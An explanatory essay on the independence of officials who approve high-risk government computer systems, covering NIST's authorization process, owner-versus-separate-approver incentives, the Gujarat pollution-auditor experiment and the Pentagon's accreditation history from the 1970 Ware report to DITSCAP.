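# Who should approve high-risk computer systems: the independence of security accreditors, from government computing to advanced AI

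## What it means to approve a computer system

Before a government computer system that holds tax records, medical files or military plans goes into service, a senior official has to decide that the remaining risks are acceptable and sign a document saying so. In the United States, the document is called an authorization to operate, or ATO, and the official who signs it is called the authorizing official. Older American texts call this approval accreditation.

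Governments disagree about which organisation the official who approves a system should belong to. Some leave the decision to the organisation that built the system or wants to use it, and others give it to a body that does neither. The same question now arises for the most advanced AI models.

### From test report to signature

Suppose a federal agency has built a database of people who receive a benefit. It holds their names, bank details and medical notes. About 2,000 caseworkers will use it, and the agency has announced that it will open on 1 March. In January, testers spend three weeks trying to log in under other people's names, reading through the server settings, interviewing the administrators and inspecting the backups. Their report lists three weaknesses: the backups are not encrypted, caseworkers' accounts stay open for up to thirty days after they leave, and nobody reads the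 logs that would show a caseworker looking up a neighbour's file.

The system owner, the manager responsible for the database, has the backups encrypted within a week, and the testers check them again. Federal agencies follow a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under it, the testers add the new result to their report but leave the original finding unchanged. Closing old accounts faster needs a change to the personnel system that will take until June, so the owner records the task, the money it needs and the date in a "plan of action and milestones". Reading the logs would take four more staff, whom the agency cannot hire, so the owner proposes leaving that weakness in place.

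All of this then goes to the authorizing official. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the large public health insurance programmes, publish their own version of this process. It requires a package of seven documents: a security and privacy plan, the testers' report, the plan of action, a risk assessment, a privacy assessment, a contingency plan and the record of a staff exercise rehearsing it. The owner's team and the agency's security staff review the package, which then goes to the chief information security officer and finally to the chief information officer, who signs for every CMS system in production and cannot delegate the job. An approval usually lasts three years, unless the system undergoes a major change sooner.

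Suppose the official in the invented case signs on 25 February, on condition that the owner fixes the old accounts by June. The agency then knowingly runs a database whose logs nobody reads. That is residual risk, the risk left after all the safeguards are in place, and it includes whatever the testers missed. CMS's examples are a dishonest insider and an attack nobody has yet seen. The official accepts this risk on behalf of many people who never see the package. A caseworker who sells a file harms the person it describes, so NIST tells officials to count harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as harm to the agency.

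### Testing a product, testing a system, approving a system

The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, distinguished three activities with similar names in its *Introduction to Certification and Accreditation* (1994). The definitions are still useful.

Product evaluation means testing a product against published criteria, without regard to where anyone will use it. A laboratory might establish that database software rejects users who lack the right password, but it could not tell whether caseworkers in forty offices share their passwords.

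Certification means examining a whole system in its actual setting, including its users, data, building, connections to other systems, written procedures and software. The practice goes back to a 1970 report for the Pentagon. Certifiers can reuse a laboratory's report on a product, but they still have to examine the rest of the system and its setting. Since about 2010, American officials have mostly called this work assessment, and the person who does it an assessor.

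Accreditation, now called authorization, is the decision itself, which the 1994 guide calls "the official management authorization to operate a system". The approval covers only one system with stated safeguards, against a stated threat, in a stated environment and with stated connections, for a fixed period. If the agency later links the benefits database to the tax authority's computers, it may need a new approval. Usage is still loose. On the CMS page, for example, the security officer who wants the chief information officer's approval "requests an ATO certification".

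The tester and the decider can be different people because they answer different questions. A finding that the backups are unencrypted should not depend on who reads it, and NIST describes assessors' findings as factual reporting. The decision also depends on the agency's circumstances. The National Computer Security Center listed the threats, how badly the organisation needs the system, the test results, the residual risk, the cost of other safeguards, the schedule, and "even political consequences". Two officials can therefore read the same test report correctly and decide differently. Suppose two agencies have identical new databases and identical test reports. One agency's old system can run until the summer, so its official refuses to approve the new one. The other agency's old system is failing, and a delay would leave 300,000 people without a payment, so its official approves the new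 one.

The two jobs also require different qualifications. The 1994 guide assigns certification to people with the technical competence to judge the safeguards. They send the approver a recommendation and a statement of residual risk, with reasons for accepting or rejecting that risk. The approver needs the authority to commit money and staff, and weighs the recommendation against all other considerations.

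### The federal procedure, step by step

NIST published the current version of its framework in December 2018. It has a preparatory step and six main steps. In the preparatory step, the agency assigns the roles and the authorizing official decides which machines and software count as part of the system.

The owner first rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm that would follow if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable. The authorizing official then reviews and approves the rating. A database of medical notes and bank details would normally rate as moderate or high.

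Next the owner selects safeguards, which NIST calls controls, such as rules on encrypting backups, closing accounts and reviewing logs. The owner starts with the standard list for the system's rating and adjusts it to the system's circumstances. The owner's engineers then implement the controls and record what they did, since the result can differ from the plan.

At the assessment step, the authorizing official, not the system's owner, chooses the assessor. The official also decides how independent the assessor must be, after consulting the agency's inspector general and others. NIST generally permits self-assessment, but its guidance on this step calls for an independent third-party assessor or team for systems of moderate or high impact. The assessors determine whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect. The owner may judge a finding trivial, but it stays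 in the report, where the official can see it.

The official reads the package, consults the agency's senior official for risk, and decides whether to authorize the system. Approval comes with conditions and normally an end date. Known weaknesses need not prevent approval, because the official can accept them outright or rely on the owner's plan to correct them after launch. If the official refuses, the system stays out of service. If it is already running, all activity on it halts (NIST, 2021). Under the 1994 guide, an approver could also grant interim approval while work continued. NIST no longer allows that, although an official may approve a short period of testing in the live environment.

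The last step, monitoring, continues as long as the system runs. Assessors retest the controls on a schedule, the owner reports changes, and the official can withdraw the authorization if the risk grows too large or the owner breaks the conditions. If an agency monitors well enough, the official may drop the authorization's end date and review the risk at set intervals instead. NIST's list of events that can reopen the decision includes a new threat, a significant change to the system, and a change of authorizing official. Including a change of official makes sense because the successor has not yet accepted the system's risk.

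### Who may accept the risk

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including information on systems that a contractor runs for it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, builds on the act in Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). Under the circular, agency heads are ultimately responsible for meeting the requirements, even when their agency uses a service provided by another agency. The circular also requires agencies to use the NIST framework. National security systems are exempt and follow their own directives, though OMB encourages their operators to apply the circular where it fits.

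Under the framework, only the agency's authorizing official can accept the risk of running a system. NIST treats the role as an inherent function of government, which only government personnel may hold, and says the purpose of the authorization step is accountability. The official can appoint a representative to run meetings, review plans and follow the testing, but the representative cannot sign the authorization.

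Contractors may therefore assess a system but not authorize it. Under the assessment and authorization (*CA*) section of NIST's catalogue of controls, an agency can get an independent assessment from another part of its own organisation or hire a public or private body to do it. If one company ran the benefits database and another tested it, a government official would still have to sign the decision to open it.

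### Ways for an approver to be independent

NIST says the system owner and the authorizing official must be different people, to avoid a conflict of interest. But they can still share a superior, a budget and a launch date.

NIST sets a standard of impartiality for assessors that it does not set for approvers. According to the *CA* section, an impartial assessor does not test their own work, act as a manager or employee of the organisation under assessment, or become an advocate for the organisation that engaged them. In its framework, NIST expects that authorizing officials will typically oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the mission it supports, which is the sort of stake that would disqualify an assessor.

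An approver's independence depends on several things, and an approver may have only some of them. One is the chain of command. If the official and the owner of the benefits database both report to the deputy head who publicly promised the 1 March date, the official takes orders from someone with a stake in the decision.

An approver's office needs its own funds, because an office paid from the programme's budget depends on the programme. The system also needs funds for repairs, and the National Computer Security Center held that an approver must be able to allocate resources to correct weaknesses. An official without that power can keep the benefits database closed but cannot pay for four people to read its logs.

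Even if an approver has a separate office and a secure budget, the person whose programme needs approval may also decide the approver's next appraisal or promotion.

The system's owner normally assembles the approval package, so the approver sees the system largely through the owner's documents. NIST offers some remedies. The approver picks the assessor, can question the assessor directly, and may appoint someone other than the owner to assemble the package. The 1994 guide also described an optional site visit, with final tests if the approver wanted them.

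Finally, an approver needs the power to refuse. On paper, an American authorizing official has full power to refuse a system, both before and after launch. In practice, that power depends on whether a superior can overrule the refusal or reassign the decision to someone more willing to approve. A panel of outside experts might see every document and not depend on the agency for orders, money or career advancement, yet still only be able to advise.

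### Three basic arrangements

When the owner approves a system, the approval comes from inside the programme that wants it. American rules stop the manager of the database from signing, but NIST notes that the authorizing official can be the "mission or business owner", the executive whose work the system supports. The head of the benefits programme could therefore approve the benefits database. The same office would then control orders, money, promotion and the launch date.

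A separate official in the same organisation works outside the programme but under the same agency head. One example is the chief information officer at CMS, who approves systems that business owners bring forward. The official's independence depends on details that an organisation chart may not show, such as who pays for the official's staff and what happens after the official refuses approval.

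An approver from an outside body works for another organisation, so the agency cannot command, pay or promote them. The agency builds and runs the system, and the outside body decides whether it may operate. The closest arrangement in NIST's catalogue is a form of joint authorization. Under *CA-6 Authorization*, an agency can appoint several authorizing officials, at least one of them from an external organisation, who accept the risk together. Their approval remains valid only while they continue to agree.

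## The arguments for and against a separate approver

People who want a separate approver think that owners put unsafe systems into service, while people who want the owner to decide think that a separate approver keeps useful and reasonably safe systems out of service. "Owner" here means both the manager who runs the system and the executive whose work it supports. Under American rules, that executive may sign the authorization.

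### Why an owner might approve too much

The first argument for a separate approver is that a system's owner will tend to accept risks that a neutral person would refuse, so someone with no stake in the launch should make the decision. The owner gains when the system opens and has a deadline to meet, while other people bear much of the loss if thieves break into it.

If the invented benefits database opens on 1 March as announced, the head of the benefits programme gets a faster service, can stop paying for the old one, and earns credit for delivering on time. These gains may matter little to a civil servant, who takes no share of any profit. A breach could end the official's career, while a smooth launch might earn only a brief mention in an appraisal. An official who thinks that way will be too cautious even about their own system. The premise that programme heads lean towards approval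 is most plausible when a programme's next budget depends on a system that its head has promised in public.

If thieves copy the database, the agency pays for an investigation and for letters to everyone affected. The people in the database may lose money, and they cannot make their medical notes secret again. NIST tries to correct for this by making the authorizing official responsible for risk to outsiders too, and a conscientious official will take that seriously. But the official's budget and career still suffer only part of the loss, and the people in the database cannot check whether the official considered their losses. The argument does not apply to systems whose failure would harm nearly no one outside the agency, such as a system for booking meeting rooms.

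Deadlines matter because the approval decision comes so late. By the time the testers report in January, the agency has announced the date and spent most of the money. In *Accepting information risk*, the security specialist Howard warned federal agencies against treating approval as a foregone conclusion, even for systems critical to their missions or old systems that are expensive to repair. Defenders of the owner can reply that many deadlines exist for good reason. The approver ought to give the date a lot of weight if the old system is about to fail and 300,000 people would go unpaid, but much less if the date rests only on a promise.

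Having a separate office approve a system does not necessarily remove the pressure to approve it. Infosecurity Magazine described a dispute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where IT security officials were reportedly pressured to sign authorizations for systems that had not completed certification. The claims were contested, but if they were true, working in a security office did not protect the officials from that pressure.

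Even if owners do approve too much, that alone does not justify giving the decision to a separate approver, who would have incentives too. The government could instead make owners bear more of the loss, for example by charging the cost of a breach to the programme's budget. It could also leave the owner in charge and make the testing more independent.

### Why a separate approver might refuse too much

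The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, held that a system's owner should approve it. An appendix to its *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) told agencies that authorization "is not a decision that should be made by the security staff". Security officials direct or carry out the daily security work, whereas the authorizing manager normally has general responsibility for the organisation that the system supports. Under the appendix, a high-risk application should be authorized at least every three years by the official in charge of the function it supports, so that the senior official "whose mission will be adversely affected by security weaknesses" would assess and accept the risk.

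This argument depends on the idea that people decide more carefully when they will suffer from a bad decision, not on managers understanding security better than security staff do. But that idea does not always favour the owner. The people whose bank details are in the benefits database would also suffer, and nobody asks them whether they accept the risk.

The Office of Management and Budget left the decision to run a major application with the manager responsible for it, but it separated other jobs. After several commenters doubted the value of reviews by people who were not independent, it said that reviews of major applications should be independent of that manager. It also recommended that one programmer write a critical piece of operating-system code and another authorize its use, so that no single person could subvert the process. Leaving the decision to the manager is defensible if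 testing finds the facts and authorization weighs them against the needs of the mission, but it is harder to defend if the manager weighs them badly for predictable reasons.

Howard argues that the owner should be the approver because the best decisions come from people who understand the system and why its data needs protection, and that is most often the manager in daily charge of the work. An outsider might not know, for example, that caseworkers need access to old files when a client appeals. The owner can explain this in the approval package, but the outsider then has to rely on that explanation. The owner's knowledge is also incomplete. A benefits manager knows what caseworkers need, but may know little about how thieves would use the records.

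The other reason is money. Howard, like the National Computer Security Center, wants an approver who can pay for repairs. An approver without a budget still has some leverage, because an outside official can also attach conditions to an approval, which Howard recommends as a way to show senior managers what repairs require. But someone who does not pay for a repair has little reason to ask whether it is worth the price.

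A separate approver can also make it unclear who answers for a breach. The owner can point to the approval, and the approver can say that the owner ran the system badly. Clear rules could reduce this problem by making the owner answer for operations and the approver for the decision to approve. Leaving both roles with the owner does not guarantee accountability either, because the official who accepted a weakness may have changed jobs by the time someone exploits it.

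The most serious objection to a separate approver is that someone who gets blamed for breaches but not for delays will keep asking for more tests and repairs. A breach makes the news, and investigators will find the approver's signature. The harm from a refusal, such as caseworkers spending another six months on slow software or some payments arriving late, is much harder to see. The Institute for Defense Analyses advised the Pentagon to let urgent systems bypass the approver's review when they would otherwise arrive too late. The owner can also complain to the agency head, which makes the delay visible to at least one powerful person, and the agency could set time limits for decisions or publish how long they take.

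### An invented example with numbers

As an invented example, suppose a system would bring $10m of benefit but has a 5% chance of a breach that would cost $500m. The expected loss is $25m, which exceeds the benefit, so the system should not be approved. But an owner who bears only 20% of the loss expects to lose $5m and gain $10m, and so approves it.

If better safeguards reduce the chance of a breach to 1%, the expected loss falls to $5m, which is less than the $10m benefit, so the system should open. A separate approver who will take the blame for the whole loss but get credit for only 20% of the benefit will refuse, because they weigh $2m of benefit against $5m of loss.

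The same two people would decide as follows at other levels of risk:

| Chance of breach | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss | Owner | Separate approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1m | $9m | approves | approves |
| 1% | $5m | $5m | approves | refuses |
| 5% | $25m | −$15m | approves | refuses |
| 15% | $75m | −$65m | refuses | refuses |

The break-even chance of a breach is $10m divided by $500m, or 2%. Each approver's own break-even chance is 2% multiplied by their share of the benefit and divided by their share of the loss. The owner has all of the benefit and 20% of the loss, so their break-even chance is 10% (2% × 1 ÷ 0.2). The separate approver has 20% of the benefit and all of the loss, so theirs is 0.4% (2% × 0.2 ÷ 1). The owner therefore wrongly approves systems with a risk between 2% and 10%, and the separate approver wrongly refuses those with a risk between 0.4%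 and 2%.

Whether an owner decides correctly depends only on the ratio between their share of the loss and their share of the benefit. An owner who bears a fifth of the loss and gets credit for a fifth of the benefit will decide correctly. It therefore matters whether civil servants gain much from a launch.

Whether the owner or the separate approver loses less money depends on how many of the systems have the higher risk. Wrongly approving a system with a 5% risk costs $15m on average, while wrongly refusing one with a 1% risk forgoes $5m. If ten systems in a hundred have a 5% risk and the other ninety a 1% risk, the owner approves them all and loses an average of $150m on the ten, while the separate approver refuses them all and forgoes $450m on the ninety. With only these two kinds of system, the separate approver does better once more than a quarter of them have the 5% risk.

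Repairs follow the same pattern. A $6m repair that reduces the risk from 5% to 1% saves $20m in expected losses, but the owner gets only $4m of that saving and so will not pay for the repair. A separate approver could insist on it but, because the approver does not pay for repairs, might then demand another $6m of work to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.3%, which would save only $3.5m.

Real officials rarely have a figure like 5%. They have a list of weaknesses and someone's opinion of how serious each one is, so an owner who wants to open a system can argue that the risk is closer to 1%, and a nervous approver can argue that it is closer to 10%.

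### Adding a second signature

One compromise is the joint authorization mentioned earlier, in which an official from another organisation shares the decision. NIST's catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), lists it as CA-6(2). According to *CA-6 Authorization*, including this official makes the decision more independent and applies the principle of separation of duties. A related option, CA-6(1), uses several officials from the same organisation.

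The outside officials in NIST's version are interested parties, whom NIST describes as "key stakeholders". NIST recommends the arrangement for connected systems, shared systems and systems that hold several organisations' information. If the benefits database held tax records, an official from the tax authority could sign too. That would give the tax authority a say over a loss it might bear, but the people receiving benefits would still have no signatory of their own. Joint authorization also appears to be optional, since CSF Tools' *CA-6*, an online copy of the control, shows neither version in NIST's standard lists for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems.

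If both officials must agree, the more cautious one decides. In the invented example, requiring a second signature would stop the owner from opening the system at a 5% risk. It would also block the system at a 1% risk if the second official got credit for only a fifth of the benefit. The choice of outsider therefore matters a great deal, because an official whose organisation will use the system has more reason to count the benefit.

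Agencies can also require a second signature for one risk. Under the 2016 circular, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, an agency must encrypt moderate- and high-impact information unless encryption is technically infeasible or would demonstrably hamper the agency's work. Even then, the authorizing official must accept the risk of not encrypting, and the chief information officer must approve it. So the head of the benefits programme could not decide alone to leave the backups unencrypted. The agency's senior privacy official must also review the approval package for any system holding personal information before the authorizing official decides.

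### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when pollution auditors no longer depend on the factories they inspect. It is a good experiment, and this literature contains no comparable one on computer approvers.

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution during three visits and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

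Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements. The board considered the reports unreliable and did little with them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. For the factories under the new rules, they made these changes:

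- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

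Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some falsification continued under the new rules. For boiler smoke, auditors' readings still fell just below the limit more often than back-check readings did.

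Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the change cannot be due entirely to better firms joining the programme. The researchers also compared these firms' figures with back-checks, and found an effect in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

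About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because water pollution was lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

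The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

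The researchers tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per factory and brought a benefit of $7,300. In a companion study, more frequent inspections brought only modest improvements at high cost, according to a summary of the project's grant on Grantome. In January 2015, the board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its own audit programme, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations and supported this one.

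The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, because anyone could have predicted that auditors chosen and paid by factories would do worse. It also said that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small works such as school buildings. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, however, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The blog is probably right that the direction of the result was predictable, but the size of the falsification and the fall in pollution were not.

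### Applying the experiment to computer approval

The Gujarat auditors were assessors under both the old rules and the new. They measured and reported pollution, and the board decided what to do about it. The experiment therefore supports having someone other than the people being assessed choose and pay the assessors. Vendors still pay the commercial laboratories that evaluate their security products. NIST's rule that the authorizing official picks the assessor helps only if that official is independent of the programme, because otherwise the owner's side still chooses its own assessor.

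The experiment cannot show whether a separate approver would refuse too much. No factory had to wait for permission to open, so the researchers could not measure the harm caused by delay. Nobody can check an approval by repeating a measurement, as the colleges did with boiler smoke. A second team can test whether the backups are encrypted, but it cannot measure whether the agency was right to open the database with nobody reading its logs. Even a breach would not prove the decision wrong, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

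The effect may not be as large elsewhere. Gujarat started with audits that sold for less than they cost to do, and a federal agency with competent testers would have less to gain. The study also covered only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

Finally, the researchers tested all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the work, and a higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the readings. An agency that gave the approval decision to an outside official, but let the owner choose the testers and write the whole approval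 package, would adopt much less than Gujarat did.

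## The 1970 Ware report and the Pentagon's approving authorities

In 1970, a task force under Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the Rand Corporation, gave the Pentagon its first detailed plan for checking the security of shared computers. Ware's group wanted outsiders to do much of the testing, while the agencies that ran the machines kept day-to-day control. Over the next three decades, the Pentagon gave those agencies a clear right to approve their own systems and made most outside testing preferred rather than required.

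### Why time-sharing forced the question

The military had traditionally protected computers by isolating them in guarded places and letting in only people cleared for the data. Most computers ran jobs in batches, one after another, so when a secret job finished, the operators could take away its tapes and erase any remaining data before starting an unclassified one.

Time-sharing removed that gap between jobs. A time-sharing computer serves many people at once by working on each person's program for a moment in turn, and its users may sit at terminals far from the machine. Secret and unclassified work could therefore be in the same computer at once, with only circuits and software to keep them apart. If the computer reassigned disc space from a classified job without wiping it first, the next user might be able to read what was left, and a guard at the door could not prevent it.

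By the spring of 1967, the military and its contractors were acquiring more and more of these machines. A group called the Research Security Administrators sent the Pentagon's security policy office a paper asking it to act. The office's superiors treated the problem as a technical one, and in June an official asked the Advanced Research Projects Agency to assemble a task force. By the autumn, the task force was working under the authority of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its members included people from the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, IBM, Lockheed and two universities.

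Ware's task force wrote the Defense Science Board report *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). In a covering memo of 11 February 1970, Ware pointed out that the Pentagon's security directives prohibited shared computers, although a few were already handling classified work. The Pentagon would have to change its policy before anyone could properly approve one. The task force believed that current technology could protect a "closed" system, in which every user had a clearance and every terminal and line was protected, but could not yet protect an "open" system, which also served uncleared people at unprotected terminals.

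### Three certifications

The task force used "certification" to mean measuring and testing a system's safeguards, much as later officials did, but it gave the certifier more power. A system needed certification before it could handle classified data, and the result set the highest classification of data it could hold. If the certifier found a machine fit for Secret data, its operators could not load Top Secret files onto it.

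Design certification covered the hardware and software before and during construction. The testers would list every component that had a security function, such as the registers that keep one program out of another's memory. For each one, they would work out how it might fail, how likely that failure was, what it would expose and which tests could show that the component worked. They would then combine the estimates into a probability that the whole system would leak. But the task force admitted that nobody could yet predict failures in complex systems with any confidence. The final figure would depend heavily on the testers' judgement, so it matters who employs them.

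The task force recommended that an agency or special team "not part of the using agency" carry out design certification, and that the team be separate from the people who designed or maintained the system. The report's technical chapters are looser. They exclude designers, builders and maintainers but would let the using agency's own experts certify the design. After a design had passed, each production copy needed only a check that its safeguards were present and working.

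Installation certification would examine a particular machine in its setting, including the equipment, the lines to remote terminals, the physical protection, the operating procedures and the organisation in charge. The task force thought a special team would "probably" do this, not necessarily under the control of the agency's head. This was more a prediction than a requirement. Ideally, the agency's own security officer would take part to learn how to conduct later certifications.

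Recertification meant repeating some of the tests at intervals and after a malfunction, a repair or a change to the system. The agency's security officer would decide which tests to repeat and set the interval together with the agency's head. Independence was therefore weakest once the system was running, even though any repair or new software could introduce a weakness. The task force added one check by requiring the operators to report every change to the certifying authority, which could call for new tests.

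The task force set its strictest independence rule for the people who tested a system by trying to break in. Designers of shared computers had found that users chained actions together in ways nobody had foreseen, sometimes with disastrous results. Certification therefore had to include a phase in which skilled people tried to defeat the safeguards. These testers could not belong to the design group or the operating agency, or be "administratively responsible to either", so a team from another office would not qualify if it took orders from the operating agency.

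### What the operating agency kept

The task force named the head of the department or agency that ran the system as its Responsible Authority. The experts who inspected the system acted for the Responsible Authority, who also decided how long and how thorough the inspections would be. The task force wanted an external group to run some of the tests, and some of them without warning, but an agency head in a hurry could still order a short inspection. The certifier's independence was also uncertain, because the task force said only that "an appropriate authority" would appoint the certifier.

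The Responsible Authority appointed a System Security Officer to run day-to-day security. This officer checked clearances, authorised access to files and chose the machine's operating level, up to the certifier's limit. The officer also decided what to do when a safeguard failed, such as shutting the machine down, keeping out new users, or bypassing every security check to run the system "wide-open".

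The task force defended this freedom with the example of a military command system, whose operators might reasonably risk a leak to keep it running because a delay could mean disaster. A technical information service, by contrast, could close without such serious harm. Howard and the Office of Management and Budget later defended owner approval on similar grounds. The task force also worried that an enemy would have good reason to recruit a single officer with so much power, so it wanted the agency to divide the responsibility within the security office.

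### The search for a technical agent

The Pentagon had no organisation ready to do the outside testing. In his memo, Ware asked the Pentagon to name a "technical agent" that would work out how to certify systems, especially their software, and then certify them. He thought the agent was needed immediately but would be hard to set up quickly, because certification was a new field that required experts in several disciplines.

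Ware suggested that the Pentagon could give the job to an existing government agency with the right skills, such as the NSA. Or it could create an agency for all the military services and have a contractor run and staff it, as it had done with the Electromagnetic Compatibility Analysis Center, which studied interference between military radio equipment. Ware called the second idea attractive.

A multi-service agency would probably have had the advantage of not belonging to the service whose computer it was testing. Its contractor, however, would have depended on the Pentagon for the next contract. The NSA already employed people who understood the problem, including the chairman of the task force's policy panel. But it had shared computer systems of its own, and if the same rule applied to everyone, an outside body would have had to certify those.

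Few people outside defence could have read this proposal at the time, because the Pentagon kept the report classified as Confidential until 1975. Rand reissued *Security Controls for Computer Systems* in 1979 for civil agencies and industry, but that edition omitted the memo, the only place where Ware had made the recommendation.

### The designated approving authority

The Pentagon issued Directive 5200.28, on the security of data-processing systems, on 18 December 1972 and an accompanying manual the following month. Officials accredited systems under this directive until a new version replaced it in March 1988. The new version let those accreditations stand but required officials to update them within three years.

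The 1988 version, the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)*, set out the powers of the designated approving authority, the official who accredited a system. The head of each military department or defence agency appointed an approver for every system under their jurisdiction, so the Army would normally choose the approver for its own systems.

The approver had to be senior enough to weigh the system's mission, give developers and owners firm directions about risk, and find resources for repairs. The same official had to approve the certification plan, the risk analysis and the certification report before accrediting the system, and so had influence over both the evidence and the decision.

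The NSA took on part of the technical agent's job. It evaluated commercial products against published criteria, known as the Orange Book, and ran a centre that could help certify working systems. But it helped with certification only "as requested", so approvers did not have to involve the NSA. The directive also required periodic reviews of working systems by people independent of the users and operators, though only "to the extent possible".

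Shared networks were an exception. Each network had its own approving authority, who could disconnect any system that broke the network's security rules, even if the system's own approver had accepted it. That approver could still let the system run alone, but a system built to exchange messages would be of little use that way.

### Higher ranks for more sensitive data

Army Regulation 380-19 required a more senior approver for more sensitive data. The National Computer Security Center gave the example of systems holding Top Secret data. For most of these, the head of a major Army command could delegate approval, but only to a general or a senior civilian executive. The full scale in the early 1990s was roughly as follows:

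| Data on the system | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
| The nuclear war plan | Director of the Joint Staff |
| Compartmented intelligence, on a shared network | Usually the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Compartmented intelligence, off shared networks, with every user cleared for all of it | The Army's deputy chief of staff for intelligence |
| Top Secret | Head of a major Army command, or a general or senior civilian executive |
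| Less sensitive classified data | Head of a major Army command, or a delegate of at least colonel's rank |
| Sensitive unclassified data | Head of a major Army command, or a delegate of at least lieutenant colonel's rank |

Compartmented intelligence is information about intelligence sources and methods that is restricted to special access groups. Army headquarters also had to agree before anyone accredited a Top Secret system that served people while holding data they were not cleared to see. That was close to the situation that had most worried Ware's task force.

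A general can find money for repairs more easily than a colonel can, and may find it easier to resist a programme manager who wants a quick signature. But higher rank does not necessarily make an approver more independent, because a general whose own troops are waiting for the system has much the same stake in opening it as a colonel would.

The Army's rules were loosest for systems it built centrally and sent to many units in identical form. If such a system held only sensitive unclassified data, its programme manager could approve it. Members of the developer's staff could certify it, provided the developer allowed them to be objective, although the Army preferred independent certifiers "where practical".

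In its 1994 guide, the National Computer Security Center advised against letting a programme manager be the approver or the approver's superior, because either arrangement might subordinate security to the programme's "cost, schedule, and performance imperatives". It also recommended that certifiers work with the developer and the programme manager but be as independent of them as possible. This was weaker than Ware's rule for penetration testers, because an organisation could always argue that more independence was not possible.

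### Separate rules for intelligence

The Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, set further rules for intelligence data. His Directive 1/16 applied to any part of the US government, and any allied government, that processed US intelligence on a computer. A military system holding such data had to comply with both Directive 1/16 and the Pentagon's Directive 5200.28.

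The two sets of rules sometimes differed. The National Computer Security Center noted that the Pentagon required a new accreditation every three years and the intelligence directive every five. When a system fell under both sets and had more than one approver, the approvers had to resolve the differences in a written agreement.

Under the Pentagon's directive, the Defense Intelligence Agency ran the security programme for military and contractor systems that held compartmented intelligence, except those under the NSA. An Army unit therefore usually needed another agency's approval to put such data on a shared network. This was the closest the Pentagon came in this period to having a separate approver.

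The Defense Intelligence Agency was outside the Army's chain of command and did not have to meet the Army's launch dates. A leak could expose the intelligence community's sources, so the agency would tend to be too cautious, like the separate approver in the earlier invented example. But it also had a reason to let military units have working systems, because intelligence is of little use if nobody can read it.

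### Four roles under DITSCAP

At the end of 1997, the Pentagon adopted a standard process for certifying and accrediting the security of all its systems, classified and unclassified. *DoD Information Technology Security Certification and Accreditation Process (DITSCAP)* (1997) required four people to agree in writing, ideally before development began, on how secure a system had to be and how the certifier would test it.

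The programme manager was responsible for engineering, the schedule and the money. The user representative represented users' interests, such as the system's availability and speed. The certifier supplied the technical expertise. The designated approving authority, "usually a senior operational commander", represented the needs of the mission, set the security requirements and made the final decision.

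The Department of Defense described these roles as providing "checks and balances", because each person would see the system differently. The arrangement did offer some protection, since a programme manager could not shorten the tests without the other three noticing. But the manager, the user representative and the commander all had reasons to want the system in service, and only the certifier's job was to find out whether it was secure.

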